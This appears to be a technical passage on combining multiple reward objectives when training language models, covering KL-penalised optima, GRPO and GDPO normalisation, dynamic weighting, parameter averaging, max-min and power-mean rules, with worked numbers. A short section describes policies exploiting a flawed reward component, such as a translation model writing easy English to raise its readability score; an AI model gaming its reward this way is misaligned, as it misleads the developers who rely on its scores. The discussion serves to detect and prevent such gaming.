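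$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_w(x,y)\big] - \kappa\, D\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The positive number $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the responses that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies are identical.

### A geometric mean of policies

The best policy under this objective takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

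$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R_w(x,y)/\kappa},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves this by setting the derivative for each response's probability to zero. The formula is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to work in control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s.

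Now suppose the developer also trained a separate policy $\pi_k$ on each component alone, with the same reference and the same $\kappa$. Each would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_k/\kappa}$. Raising each one to the power of its weight and multiplying them together gives

$$\prod_k \pi_k^{w_k} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\sum_k w_k}\; e^{\sum_k w_k r_k/\kappa} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{R_w/\kappa}.$$

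The right-hand side is the optimum for the weighted reward, up to the constant $Z$. So the optimal policy is the weighted geometric mean of the component policies, rescaled so its probabilities sum to one. The last step works only because the weights sum to one. If they summed to two, the product would contain the square of the reference policy, and we would have to divide out one copy.

Take two components, three possible responses and equal weights:

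| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first component | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Trained on the second component | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Trained on the weighted reward | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Picks one of the first two policies at random | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |

For response 1, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.01} = 0.089$, and for response 2 it is 0.19. Dividing by the total of 0.369 gives the third row. Each component's policy produces response 2, the compromise, less than a fifth of the time, but the combined policy produces it about half the time, because each component's policy gives the other's most likely response a very low probability. Response 2 stays the combined policy's most likely response as long as both weights are between about 0.33 and 0.67.

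The strength of the penalty matters as much as the weights. If $\kappa$ were a quarter of its original value, the combined policy would give the compromise 91% of the time. In the 60/40 example, suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce A or B. If $\kappa$ equals $1/\beta$, the trained policy picks A 60% of the time, as people did. If $\kappa$ is half that, it picks A 69% of the time, and as $\kappa$ approaches zero, the probability of picking A approaches 100%. A developer who wants the policy to keep some of the variety in people's choices therefore has reason to take $\beta$ into account when setting $\kappa$.

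### MORAL's theorem

Peschl and colleagues proved a closely related result for MORAL, their method for combining reward functions learned from several experts' demonstrations. Each learned reward function $r_i$ implies a distribution $p_i$ over trajectories, in which a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. The policy is trained on the weighted reward plus a bonus for randomness, which takes the place of the KL penalty. Their Theorem 3.1 states that, for non-negative weights that sum to one, the best policy is

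$$\pi^* = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_i w_i\, D\big(\pi \,\|\, p_i\big).$$

The proof expands each divergence into the average of $\ln \pi - r_i$ along the policy's trajectories, plus a constant. Because the weights sum to one, the $\ln \pi$ terms in the weighted sum add up to a single $\ln \pi$. The weighted sum therefore equals the training objective with its sign reversed, plus constants that don't depend on the policy.

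The same step works with a reference policy. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) shows that the penalised objective for any reward equals a constant minus $\kappa$ times the divergence from that reward's own optimal policy. Averaging over the components gives

$$J(\pi) = \text{constant} - \kappa \sum_k w_k\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k).$$

In the three-response example, the weighted divergence is 1.00 for the geometric mean, 1.22 for the random choice between policies, and 1.73 for either component policy alone.

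Divergence in this direction is large when the policy often does something that an expert would almost never do. The policy therefore receives a large penalty for anything that all the experts avoid, such as breaking vases, under any weights on the simplex.

MORAL's main experiments don't quite match the theorem, because the weights didn't have to sum to one and one component was hand-written. For that case, Peschl and colleagues suggest treating the weighted divergence as a penalty for deviating from the experts' behavior while the policy pursues the hand-written reward. More generally, these results describe an optimum that real training only approaches, and some of the methods below drop the penalty.

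### Logits that maximise their own reward

It is tempting to make the logits trainable and let the same optimiser adjust them along with the policy. Let $\bar r_k$ be the average score of the policy's responses on component $k$. The gradient of the average weighted reward is then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_k} \sum_j w_j \bar r_j = w_k\Big(\bar r_k - \sum_j w_j \bar r_j\Big).$$

Every component that scores above the weighted average gains weight, whether or not anyone cares about it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) proves that in a softmax mixture of fixed policies, which has the same algebra, all the weight moves to the highest scorer, and that if several tie for the highest score, the one that started with the most weight keeps pulling ahead.

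With two components whose average scores are 2 and 1, equal starting weights and a step size of 1, the weight on the first component passes 90% after seven steps and 99% after about 53. In practice the policy changes too, which tends to speed up the collapse. More weight on a component makes the policy better at it, which raises its score and increases its weight further.

The reward function that receives all the weight can also be arbitrary. Adding ten to every harmlessness score changes no Bradley-Terry prediction, but it could shift all the weight to harmlessness when the weights are trained to maximise the weighted reward. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a system learns both a policy and the function that decodes its rewards. If both are trained only to maximise the decoded reward, the decoder learns to assign full reward to everything.

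Adjusting the logits to *minimise* the weighted reward moves all the weight to the lowest-scoring reward function. Someone might do this deliberately to protect the worst-performing objective (the max-min rule), but it doesn't recover people's priorities either.

The weights need their own training signal, such as human comparisons of responses. The developer can fit the logits to these comparisons, hold them fixed while the policy trains, then collect comparisons of the new policy's responses and fit the logits again. In code, the developer holds the logits fixed by blocking the policy's gradient from reaching them.

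### How normalisation can erase the weights

Many recent experiments train language models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each prompt, the model produces a group of responses. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result is the response's *advantage*, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely.

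Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that the division discards information when the reward is a sum. Take two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. Whether the responses' totals are 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. A response that wins on both rewards therefore gets the same advantage as one that wins on a single reward.

The weights suffer in the same way. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the better response has these advantages:

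| The better response is | GRPO | GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead on both rewards | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Ahead on the first, level on the second | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Ahead on the first, behind on the second | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Level on the first, ahead on the second | 0.71 | 0.21 |

GDPO, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward separately within the group, then multiplies by the weights and adds. A final step normalises the totals across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable without erasing the differences between prompts. (MO-GRPO, from Ichihara and colleagues, had already normalised each reward separately, without the batch step.)

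Normalising the rewards separately also fixes a problem that arises when two rewards trade off against each other. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that their total may then hardly vary within a group. GRPO divides by this tiny standard deviation and turns noise into large advantages.

Over five runs of a tool-calling task, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO's division was left out, the model never learned the format. On mathematics problems, GDPO helped the smallest model most, raising its accuracy on the AIME competition from 23.1% to 29.4%. Larger models did slightly better with GRPO on a few of the other benchmarks.

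GDPO has a serious drawback when the weights were fitted to comparisons, because it no longer trains on the fitted reward. In the ibuprofen example, normalising within the pair has the same effect as replacing the scores with ranks, so training would favour the one-line answer even though the careful one has the higher weighted reward. Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it.

A milder option is to divide each component by one number for the whole batch, so that large reward gaps on one prompt still count for more than small gaps on another. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for synthetic speech, with rewards for the speaker's voice, the accuracy of the words and the sound quality. Dividing by numbers measured once, before the weights were fitted, would preserve the meaning of the weights.

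*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still combines the rewards before each update, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other in the gradient. Any weighted sum allows this interference, which is not necessarily a fault if the weights express how people want such conflicts settled.

### When the policy ignores the weights

Even with a sound algorithm, changing a weight may hardly change the policy. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Normalized to sum to one, their weights on length were 0.50, 0.43, 0.33 and 0.20, with the rest on correctness. Lowering the length weight from 0.50 to 0.33 had little effect on how often responses to AIME problems exceeded the limit, but at 0.20 they clearly exceeded it more often. They attribute this to the two objectives differing in difficulty, since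 a model can learn to write less much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems.

Part of the reason may be that GRPO normalises rewards within each group. If every response in a group is wrong, as often happens on hard problems, their rewards can differ only because of length. The normalisation then cancels the weight on length, so a weight of 0.01 would have the same effect as 0.50.

Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long responses, as a developer would expect. However, the conditional reward is no longer a weighted sum of the two original rewards.

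*COPO* (2025) describes a similar failure in which a model quickly masters a required format and neglects its reasoning. Once every response in a group gets the same score, the model has nothing left to learn from that group. But models don't always learn format first. In the tool-calling experiment in *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026), correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format score rose only later.

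### Weights that move during training

If some components are easier to learn than others, an algorithm can shift weight towards the ones that still need work. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, do this by comparing gradients. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of component $k$'s average reward with respect to the policy's parameters. At each step, they compute

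$$I_k = g_k \cdot \sum_j g_j, \qquad w_k \leftarrow \frac{w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta I_j/\mu}},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\mu$ limits how fast the weights move. This has the form of the multiplicative update, with $I_k$ in place of evidence from people's choices. The weights at any point are a softmax of everything the components have accumulated so far.

Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and conciseness are (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, −1). They add up to (4, 1), so the three values of $I_k$ are 13, 5 and −1. With equal starting weights and $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, the new weights are 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15. Accuracy gains weight because its gradient is large and points the same way as the total.

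$I_k$ measures how much a small step on component $k$ would raise the unweighted sum of all the rewards. The method has no stated priorities, but measuring progress by this sum treats all components as equally important in their current units.

Lu and colleagues prove that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the step sizes shrink fast enough. The bound rules out complete collapse, but it is loose. With three components, gradients of length at most 1 and step sizes $\eta/\mu$ that add up to 1, it allows one weight to become about 400 times another.

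They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with three rewards, for correct answers, short responses and clear step-by-step reasoning. Each reward was 0 or 1. The baselines were three sets of fixed weights, one favouring accuracy, one balancing the objectives and one favouring efficiency. Each entry in the table gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on the run's *Pareto frontier*, where no objective can improve without another getting worse.

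| Training algorithm | Moving weights | Fixed weights, same settings | Fixed weights, constant learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 0.98 | 83.0–83.6%, 831–861, 0.95–0.96 | 83.2–83.7%, 650–701, 0.94–0.97 |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.87 | 75.5–76.4%, 1,336–1,375, 0.83–0.85 | 77.8–79.8%, 676–872, 0.98–0.99 |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 0.98 | 81.5–83.0%, 824–1,100, 0.91–0.94 | 82.0–83.0%, 565–720, 0.94–0.97 |

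Under the same settings, moving weights did better than fixed weights on almost every measure. The last column shows fixed weights from the same team's other experiment, which used a constant learning rate instead of a declining one. These fixed weights did about as well as the moving weights with GRPO and RLOO. With REINFORCE, they gave much shorter and clearer responses with almost the same accuracy. The training settings seem to have mattered at least as much as moving the weights.

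The method assumes that the gradient of the weighted reward is the weighted sum of the component gradients. *Clipping*, which limits how far one update can change the policy, breaks this assumption, so Lu and colleagues set the limits so high that they never applied. They report that training went better without clipping. They also left out the KL penalty, so the geometric-mean result doesn't describe their policies. They acknowledge that the gains were limited on two models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter responses were consistently less accurate.

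Their other experiment tested a second method, which keeps the developer's weights and multiplies every reward by a common factor. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint has extended the Pareto frontier. A common factor can't change the balance between components, and GRPO should cancel it, because it usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The GRPO runs with and without the factor still differed by up to about 80 tokens, probably because two runs can vary that much by chance.

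SAW, the method of He and colleagues, avoids computing extra gradients. It sets each weight in proportion to the component's *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of its scores in the current batch divided by their mean. The idea is that once the policy has mastered a component, the small differences that remain are mostly noise. In this example, adapted from theirs, the first reward is nearly mastered and the second has just begun to distinguish one response from the rest:

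| Response | First reward | Second reward | Advantage, equal weights | Advantage, SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.63 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, noise in the first reward cancels the only useful signal and makes response 2 look best. SAW gives the second reward 99% of the weight, so response 1 scores highest.

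Adding SAW raised tool-calling accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the base algorithm was GRPO or GDPO. He and colleagues averaged these figures over four evaluation runs, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Both methods' weights track learning progress rather than how much people value each component. This could be dangerous for harmlessness. Suppose a safe response scores 1, a dangerous one scores 0, and 1% of responses are dangerous. Harmlessness then has a coefficient of variation of about 0.10. If helpfulness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its coefficient is 0.50, and SAW gives harmlessness only 17% of the weight. SAW weights a component with rare but serious failures as if the policy had almost mastered it.

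He and colleagues let developers multiply SAW's weights by separate priority weights, which could come from a softmax fitted to comparisons. Keeping the two sets of weights separate is sensible, but the policy still trains on their product. In the example, equal priorities would leave harmlessness with a weight of 17%. A developer who wants the final policy to reflect people's priorities could use SAW early in training and the fitted weights alone at the end.

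### Changing the weights after training

A policy trained on one set of weights is stuck with them. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, offer a way to postpone the decision:

1. Starting from the same pre-trained model, train one network on each component reward.
2. Choose coefficients $\lambda_k$ on the simplex.
3. Average the networks' parameters, using those coefficients, and use the resulting single network.

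Changing the coefficients takes no further training. With ten components, the method needs ten training runs, while a separate run for each point on an even grid of weights would take thousands. The developer can use softmax weights fitted to a user's comparisons as the coefficients, or try several sets and keep the one that scores best on test prompts.

The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is that, on every reward, the averaged network scores at least as high as the separate networks do on average. The second is that the averaged networks cover the Pareto frontier. If the second holds, then for any reward weights, some average of the networks' parameters is optimal, though its coefficients may differ from the reward weights.

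Rame and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model that wrote summaries. They compared the averaged networks with networks trained on various weighted rewards by measuring the area between each set of results and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Averaging did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), using a fraction of the compute.

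If a network's scores for each possible next word were a linear function of its parameters, averaging the parameters would average the scores, and the next-word probabilities would be exactly the weighted geometric mean. Real networks aren't linear, but fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way from a shared starting point, where a linear approximation is more reasonable. Even so, *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) constructs a case in which no average of the parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward.

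Another weakness is that each network in the average trains on a single reward, so no other reward keeps it from exploiting a flaw in that one. Wang, Tian and colleagues found that training their speech model on one score often raised that score but lowered the others.

### When one component has a flaw

A policy can exploit a weighted reward through whichever component is easiest to exploit. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the difference in reward between a policy that exploits a component and one that doesn't into the gain on that component and the losses on all the others. Exploitation increases the total reward whenever the weighted gain is larger than the weighted losses. A small weight therefore gives little protection against a score with no upper limit. If a flaw in a reward model lets the policy gain 40 points, a weight of 0.05 still leaves a gain of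 2. Capping the scores or strengthening the KL penalty limits the damage.

The model that wrote easy English when Ichihara and colleagues asked it for readable Japanese is a good example, because its total reward went up:

| Llama model | Translation accuracy | Readability | Sum | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | – |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
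| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

The last column comes from GPT-4o-mini, a separate language model that compared the translations and was not used in training. GRPO produced the best of the three translators as measured by the sum, but the worst according to GPT-4o-mini.

The developer should plot each component separately, without its weight, and compare it with its value before training, because the weighted reward alone would not have revealed this problem. Here, the warning sign was a fall in accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. It also helps to keep at least one evaluator out of the reward, since a policy can't learn to exploit a score it never trains on.

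Average scores can also hide a few bad responses. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, the length score stayed almost perfect throughout GRPO training, but the longest response in each batch began to grow sharply after about 400 steps. The scores of the worst few responses on each component are worth plotting separately, particularly for harmlessness.

The developer needs new human comparisons of the current policy's responses to detect a component that no longer matches people's preferences, because none of these plots shows this. If a component's preferences used to match people's choices in 70% of comparisons and now match in only half, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the component, and the developer needs to repair it before refitting the weights.

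## When to combine objectives by another rule

An assistant could answer the ibuprofen question with confident instructions that ignore the bleeding risk, with a flat refusal, or with cautious general advice. Suppose these answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the weighted rewards are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so no weights on the simplex select the cautious answer, even though neither of the others scores higher on both criteria.

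On a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness, outcomes with the same weighted reward lie on a straight line. Maximising the weighted reward means moving that line outwards as far as possible while it still touches an attainable outcome. The cautious answer lies below the line joining the other two answers, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so at least one of them has a higher weighted reward whatever the weights.

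But a policy can also choose at random, with equal probability, between the confident answer and the refusal. Its average score is then (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the cautious answer on both criteria. A weighted sum is enough here for a developer who cares only about averages, but not for one who needs every answer to be acceptable, because the random policy gives half the patients dangerous advice and the other half no help.

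### Averages and single answers

The difference comes from the order of two steps. Take the minimum of the two scores as the rule of combination:

| | Always the cautious answer | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then take the minimum | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Take the minimum for each answer, then average | 0.4 | 0 |

A weighted sum gives the same result whether the objectives are combined before or after averaging over answers. Every nonlinear rule has two versions, one applied to the policy's average scores and one applied to each answer's scores before averaging, and the two can lead to opposite policies.

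The version for single answers is easy to use with a language model that gets its reward once, at the end. The developer applies the rule to the component scores and trains on the result as usual. The rule is harder to use with an agent that collects rewards over many steps. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out that nonlinear rules break the assumption behind the Bellman equation, which calculates a step's value by adding its reward to the value of the steps that follow.

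### Do weighted sums miss part of the frontier?

Lu and colleagues justify changing the weights during training partly by claiming that fixed linear weights "provably" miss the non-convex parts of the Pareto frontier, where it bends inwards. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also calls it well known that weighted sums may fail there. The claim is correct if a policy must pick one outcome from a fixed list, as with the three answers above.

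When an environment has finitely many states and actions, the average outcomes of policies that can randomise form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with no dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves this, and also that maximising weighted sums with positive weights finds every Pareto-optimal policy and no others. Softmax weights are always positive, so the result applies to them. A weight of zero can also select policies that aren't Pareto-optimal. For example, with weights of (1, 0), outcomes of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) tie, although the second is better.

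Language models sample their responses, so they can randomise. *Panacea* (2024) proves that weighted sums recover the whole frontier for language models if the attainable outcomes form a convex set. Lu and colleagues object that the mapping from a model's parameters to its outcomes is highly non-convex. This is true, and it makes the frontier harder to reach by gradient descent whichever rule the developer uses, but it doesn't make the set of attainable outcomes non-convex.

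There are exceptions. A small network may be unable to represent the mixture it needs, although the developer could choose randomly between two networks at the start of each conversation. A model that always returns its most likely response doesn't randomise at all, but it can still answer half of its prompts confidently and refuse the other half. When the scores are averages over many prompts, this fills in much of the dent in the trade-off curve.

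Qiu and colleagues raise a better objection about flat stretches of the frontier. Suppose the only actions score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Their mixtures lie on the straight line between these points. With equal weights, all the mixtures tie. With any other weights, one of the two actions scores highest. So the even split is optimal for some weights, but no weights make it the only optimum.

The KL penalty largely resolves this objection. If the reference policy is equally likely to take either action and $\kappa$ is 0.1, equal weights give an even split. A weight of 0.55 on the first objective makes the policy take the action that favours it 65% of the time, and a weight of 0.6 makes it 77%. With the penalty, each mixture of actions has its own weights, although those weights also depend on $\kappa$ and the reference policy.

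Qiu and colleagues recommend *Tchebycheff scalarisation*, which works without a penalty. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall,

$$\max_k\; w_k\,\big(r_k^* - \bar r_k\big),$$

where $\bar r_k$ is the policy's average score on component $k$ and $r_k^*$ is the highest average that any policy can reach. (They add a tiny constant to each shortfall.) In the two-action example, equal weights select (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 select (0.56, 0.44).

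The developer first has to estimate each $r_k^*$, which may take a training run per component. The maximum also has sharp corners, where the gradient jumps from one component to another. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smooth version:

$$-\mu \log \sum_k \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(r_k^* - \bar r_k)}{\mu}\right).$$

Policies maximise this quantity. As $\mu$ shrinks, it approaches the original rule, and as $\mu$ grows, it ranks policies like a weighted sum. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that on a convex polytope, the smooth version gives exactly one outcome for each set of positive weights and can reach the whole frontier. In the language-model experiments of *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), the smooth version performed better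 and was more stable than the original. On the test problems in *GraphAllocBench* (2026), it handled non-convex frontiers better than weighted sums did, but still had trouble when the frontier was also broken into separate pieces.

Coverage is therefore a weak reason to abandon weighted sums for language models. A better reason, given in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), is that linear functions cannot always adequately express what a user prefers.

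### Three groups and three rules

Suppose a developer has to choose between three policies, and three groups of users rate each of them from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | **0.633** | 0.081 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.567 | **0.180** | 0.50 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.530 | 0.149 | **0.52** |

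A ranks highest under equal weights, B under the product, and C under the max-min rule. Someone who rejects the Pareto premise of Harsanyi's theorem because they care about equality might well prefer B or C.

A weighted sum can select any of the three. If group 3 has weight $v$ and the other two groups split the rest equally, A wins when $v$ is below 0.43, B wins between 0.43 and 0.62, and C wins above 0.62. But the weights are the same for every topic, so a developer who gives group 3 half the weight to get B will also favour that group on topics where it is already the best served. The product and the minimum give priority to whichever group is doing badly on a given topic.

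This flexibility requires more from the scores. Here is what each rule picks after a change to group 3's scale:

| Change to all of group 3's scores | Equal weights | Product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 1 | A | A | A |
| Multiply by 10 | C | B | A |

Adding objectives requires comparable units, but each objective can have its own zero. A product works even when the units differ, as long as each group has a meaningful zero. Max-min compares levels directly, so it requires both comparable units and a common zero. Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, so anyone who replaces the weighted sum with one of these rules has to supply one. Dividing the components by their standard deviations isn't enough, because that puts them on a common scale without setting a zero.

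### The max-min rule

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy to maximise

$$\min_k\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \kappa\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with one reward function for each group of people. If the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group, the method sorts them:

1. Start with as many reward models as there are supposed to be groups.
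2. Assign each person to the reward model that best explains their choices.
3. Refit each reward model to the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy, take a training step on that group's reward, and repeat.

In a small experiment, GPT-2 was trained to write film reviews. The majority, which supplied 80% of the preference data, wanted positive reviews, and the minority wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model fitted to everyone's preferences produced positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy's reviews were both positive and short.

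The larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2, and GPT-4 simulated the users. Each row below is a pair of groups with different tastes, and each cell gives the trained model's win rates against the original, as judged for the first and second group.

| Pair | Max-min | Single reward, equal numbers | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5%, 60.0% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 55.1%, 45.1% |
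| P2 | 54.5%, 56.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.0%, 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8%, 55.6% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, training on the single reward left the smaller group worse off than before. The max-min policy did better for that group in all three pairs, without doing worse for the larger one. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the consistent improvement across pairs is more convincing than any single gap. The max-min policy's lead over a single reward fitted to equal numbers from both groups was mostly one to three points.

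The max-min policy also differed from the baselines in two ways. It used a separate reward function for each group instead of one learned from everyone's choices, and it combined those rewards by the max-min rule. Training a policy on an equally weighted sum of the two separate rewards would have shown how much the rule itself contributed. In what they call an impossibility result, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a policy trained on a single pooled reward must serve a distinctive minority worse than a policy made for that minority would. But when groups want opposite things, the same is true of any single policy, including a max-min one.

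*MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) shows that max-min is the same as training on a weighted sum with the least favourable weights on the simplex. For the three policies above, those weights are 0.192, 0.192 and 0.615, which give B and C a weighted score of 0.538 each and A a score of 0.408. Correspondingly, a policy that mixes 23% of B with 77% of C gives every group an average of 0.538, slightly better than the 0.52 that C guarantees on its own.

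With a KL penalty, the max-min policy is again a weighted geometric mean of the component policies. For one prompt, the right weights minimise the sum of the unscaled geometric mean over all responses. In the earlier example with three responses, that sum was 0.369 at equal weights, and it is 1 when either policy has all the weight, so by symmetry the max-min policy uses equal weights. Wang, Gui and colleagues find the weights with a multiplicative update and need no reinforcement learning once each component has its own policy. They report results comparable to MaxMin-RLHF's with much less computation.

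Before taking the minimum, they subtract from each reward the best penalised score that a policy trained on that reward alone could achieve. Their max-min policy therefore minimises the *largest* divergence $D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$ from any component's policy, while a weighted sum minimises the weighted average of those divergences. The choice of zero affects which option the rule selects. If each group measures its loss from its own best option in the table, the largest losses are 0.45 under A, 0.30 under B and 0.38 under C, so protecting the worst-off group now means choosing B.

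The main weakness of max-min is that one bad reward function can determine the choice. Suppose the developer adds a fourth reward model that is broken and gives A, B and C scores of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04. Each is that policy's lowest score, so max-min now picks A regardless of the three groups' scores. The product still picks B, and equal weights still pick A. An accurate reward function can also have too much influence. For example, max-min ranks (0.52, 0.52, 0.52) above (0.90, 0.90, 0.51), which few people would defend.

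### Products and power means

The *weighted power mean* contains the sum, the product and the minimum as special cases:

$$M_p = \Big(\sum_k w_k\, r_k^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1.$$

At $p = 1$ the weighted power mean is the weighted sum. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the weighted geometric mean, which ranks options like the product when the weights are equal, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it becomes the minimum. With equal weights and the three policies above, A scores highest when $p$ is above about 0.61, B when $p$ is between about −20 and 0.61, and C when $p$ is below about −20. A lower $p$ penalizes inequality between objectives more, so B is the choice for a wide range of moderate penalties, and C, the max-min choice, is best only when the penalty is extreme.

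In bargaining theory, the product is named after John Nash. Williams (2024) notes in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* that it is the only rule that meets four conditions: it never picks an option when another is better for everyone, it treats everyone alike, it doesn't depend on the units used to measure each person's utility, and it doesn't depend on options that nobody would pick.

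A policy trained directly on a power mean must be retrained whenever $p$ or the weights change. In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) replace the power mean with a series of weighted sums. They choose a target $c$ and define the set of outcomes whose power mean is at least $c$. The algorithm finds the direction from the policy's current average scores to the nearest point in that set and uses it to set the weights for the next sum.

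Suppose the current policy is A and the target is a minimum of 0.5. The nearest acceptable outcome is (0.9, 0.9, 0.5), so the next weighted sum gives group 3 all the weight and selects C. Mixing in more of C raises group 3's average until it reaches 0.5, with C used about 89% of the time. The practical version can use the geometric mean of existing component policies for each weighted sum, so it needs almost no further training. Xiong and Singh prove that the algorithm converges.

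The method requires non-negative scores and a target that someone must choose. With a target of 0.5, it stops at a mixture of A and C that gives the first two groups 0.56, although B would give them 0.60 and still satisfy group 3. A higher target would prevent this, but the developer doesn't know in advance how high it can be. Xiong and Singh also introduce the power mean as a reward for each response, but then solve a version that applies it to average scores. For the answers to the ibuprofen question, with $p$ at minus infinity, the first version selects the cautious answer and the second selects the coin toss.

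Products are also very sensitive to scores near zero. Raising one score from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, just as raising another from 0.4 to 0.8 does. If the small score is mostly noise, the noise will dominate training.

### Requiring every score to be good enough

The log-sigmoid transformation of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues does not require positive scores. It subtracts a reference score from each reward and takes the log-sigmoid of the difference before adding the results. This amounts to applying the product rule to the probabilities of beating each reference. If the scores of the three answers to the ibuprofen question are these probabilities, the cautious answer beats both references 16% of the time and the other two never do. The transformation applies to single responses, so choosing between a dangerous answer and a refusal by coin toss gains nothing.

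It is also a sum of reshaped scores, so reshaping the terms can give one objective something close to a veto, provided its term can fall without limit while the others are bounded above.

The ceiling also reduces how much a policy gains from very high scores. With $\kappa$ at 1, when a response's chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training on the raw reward makes the response ten times as likely, while training on the transformed reward makes it only 1% more likely.

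Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model on rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied the KL penalty and judged the results with an evaluator not used in training. At every distance from the starting model, the transformed rewards improved both qualities together more than the raw rewards did. The policy trained on the raw sum usually lost on one of the two qualities, and its results got worse as it moved far from the starting model.

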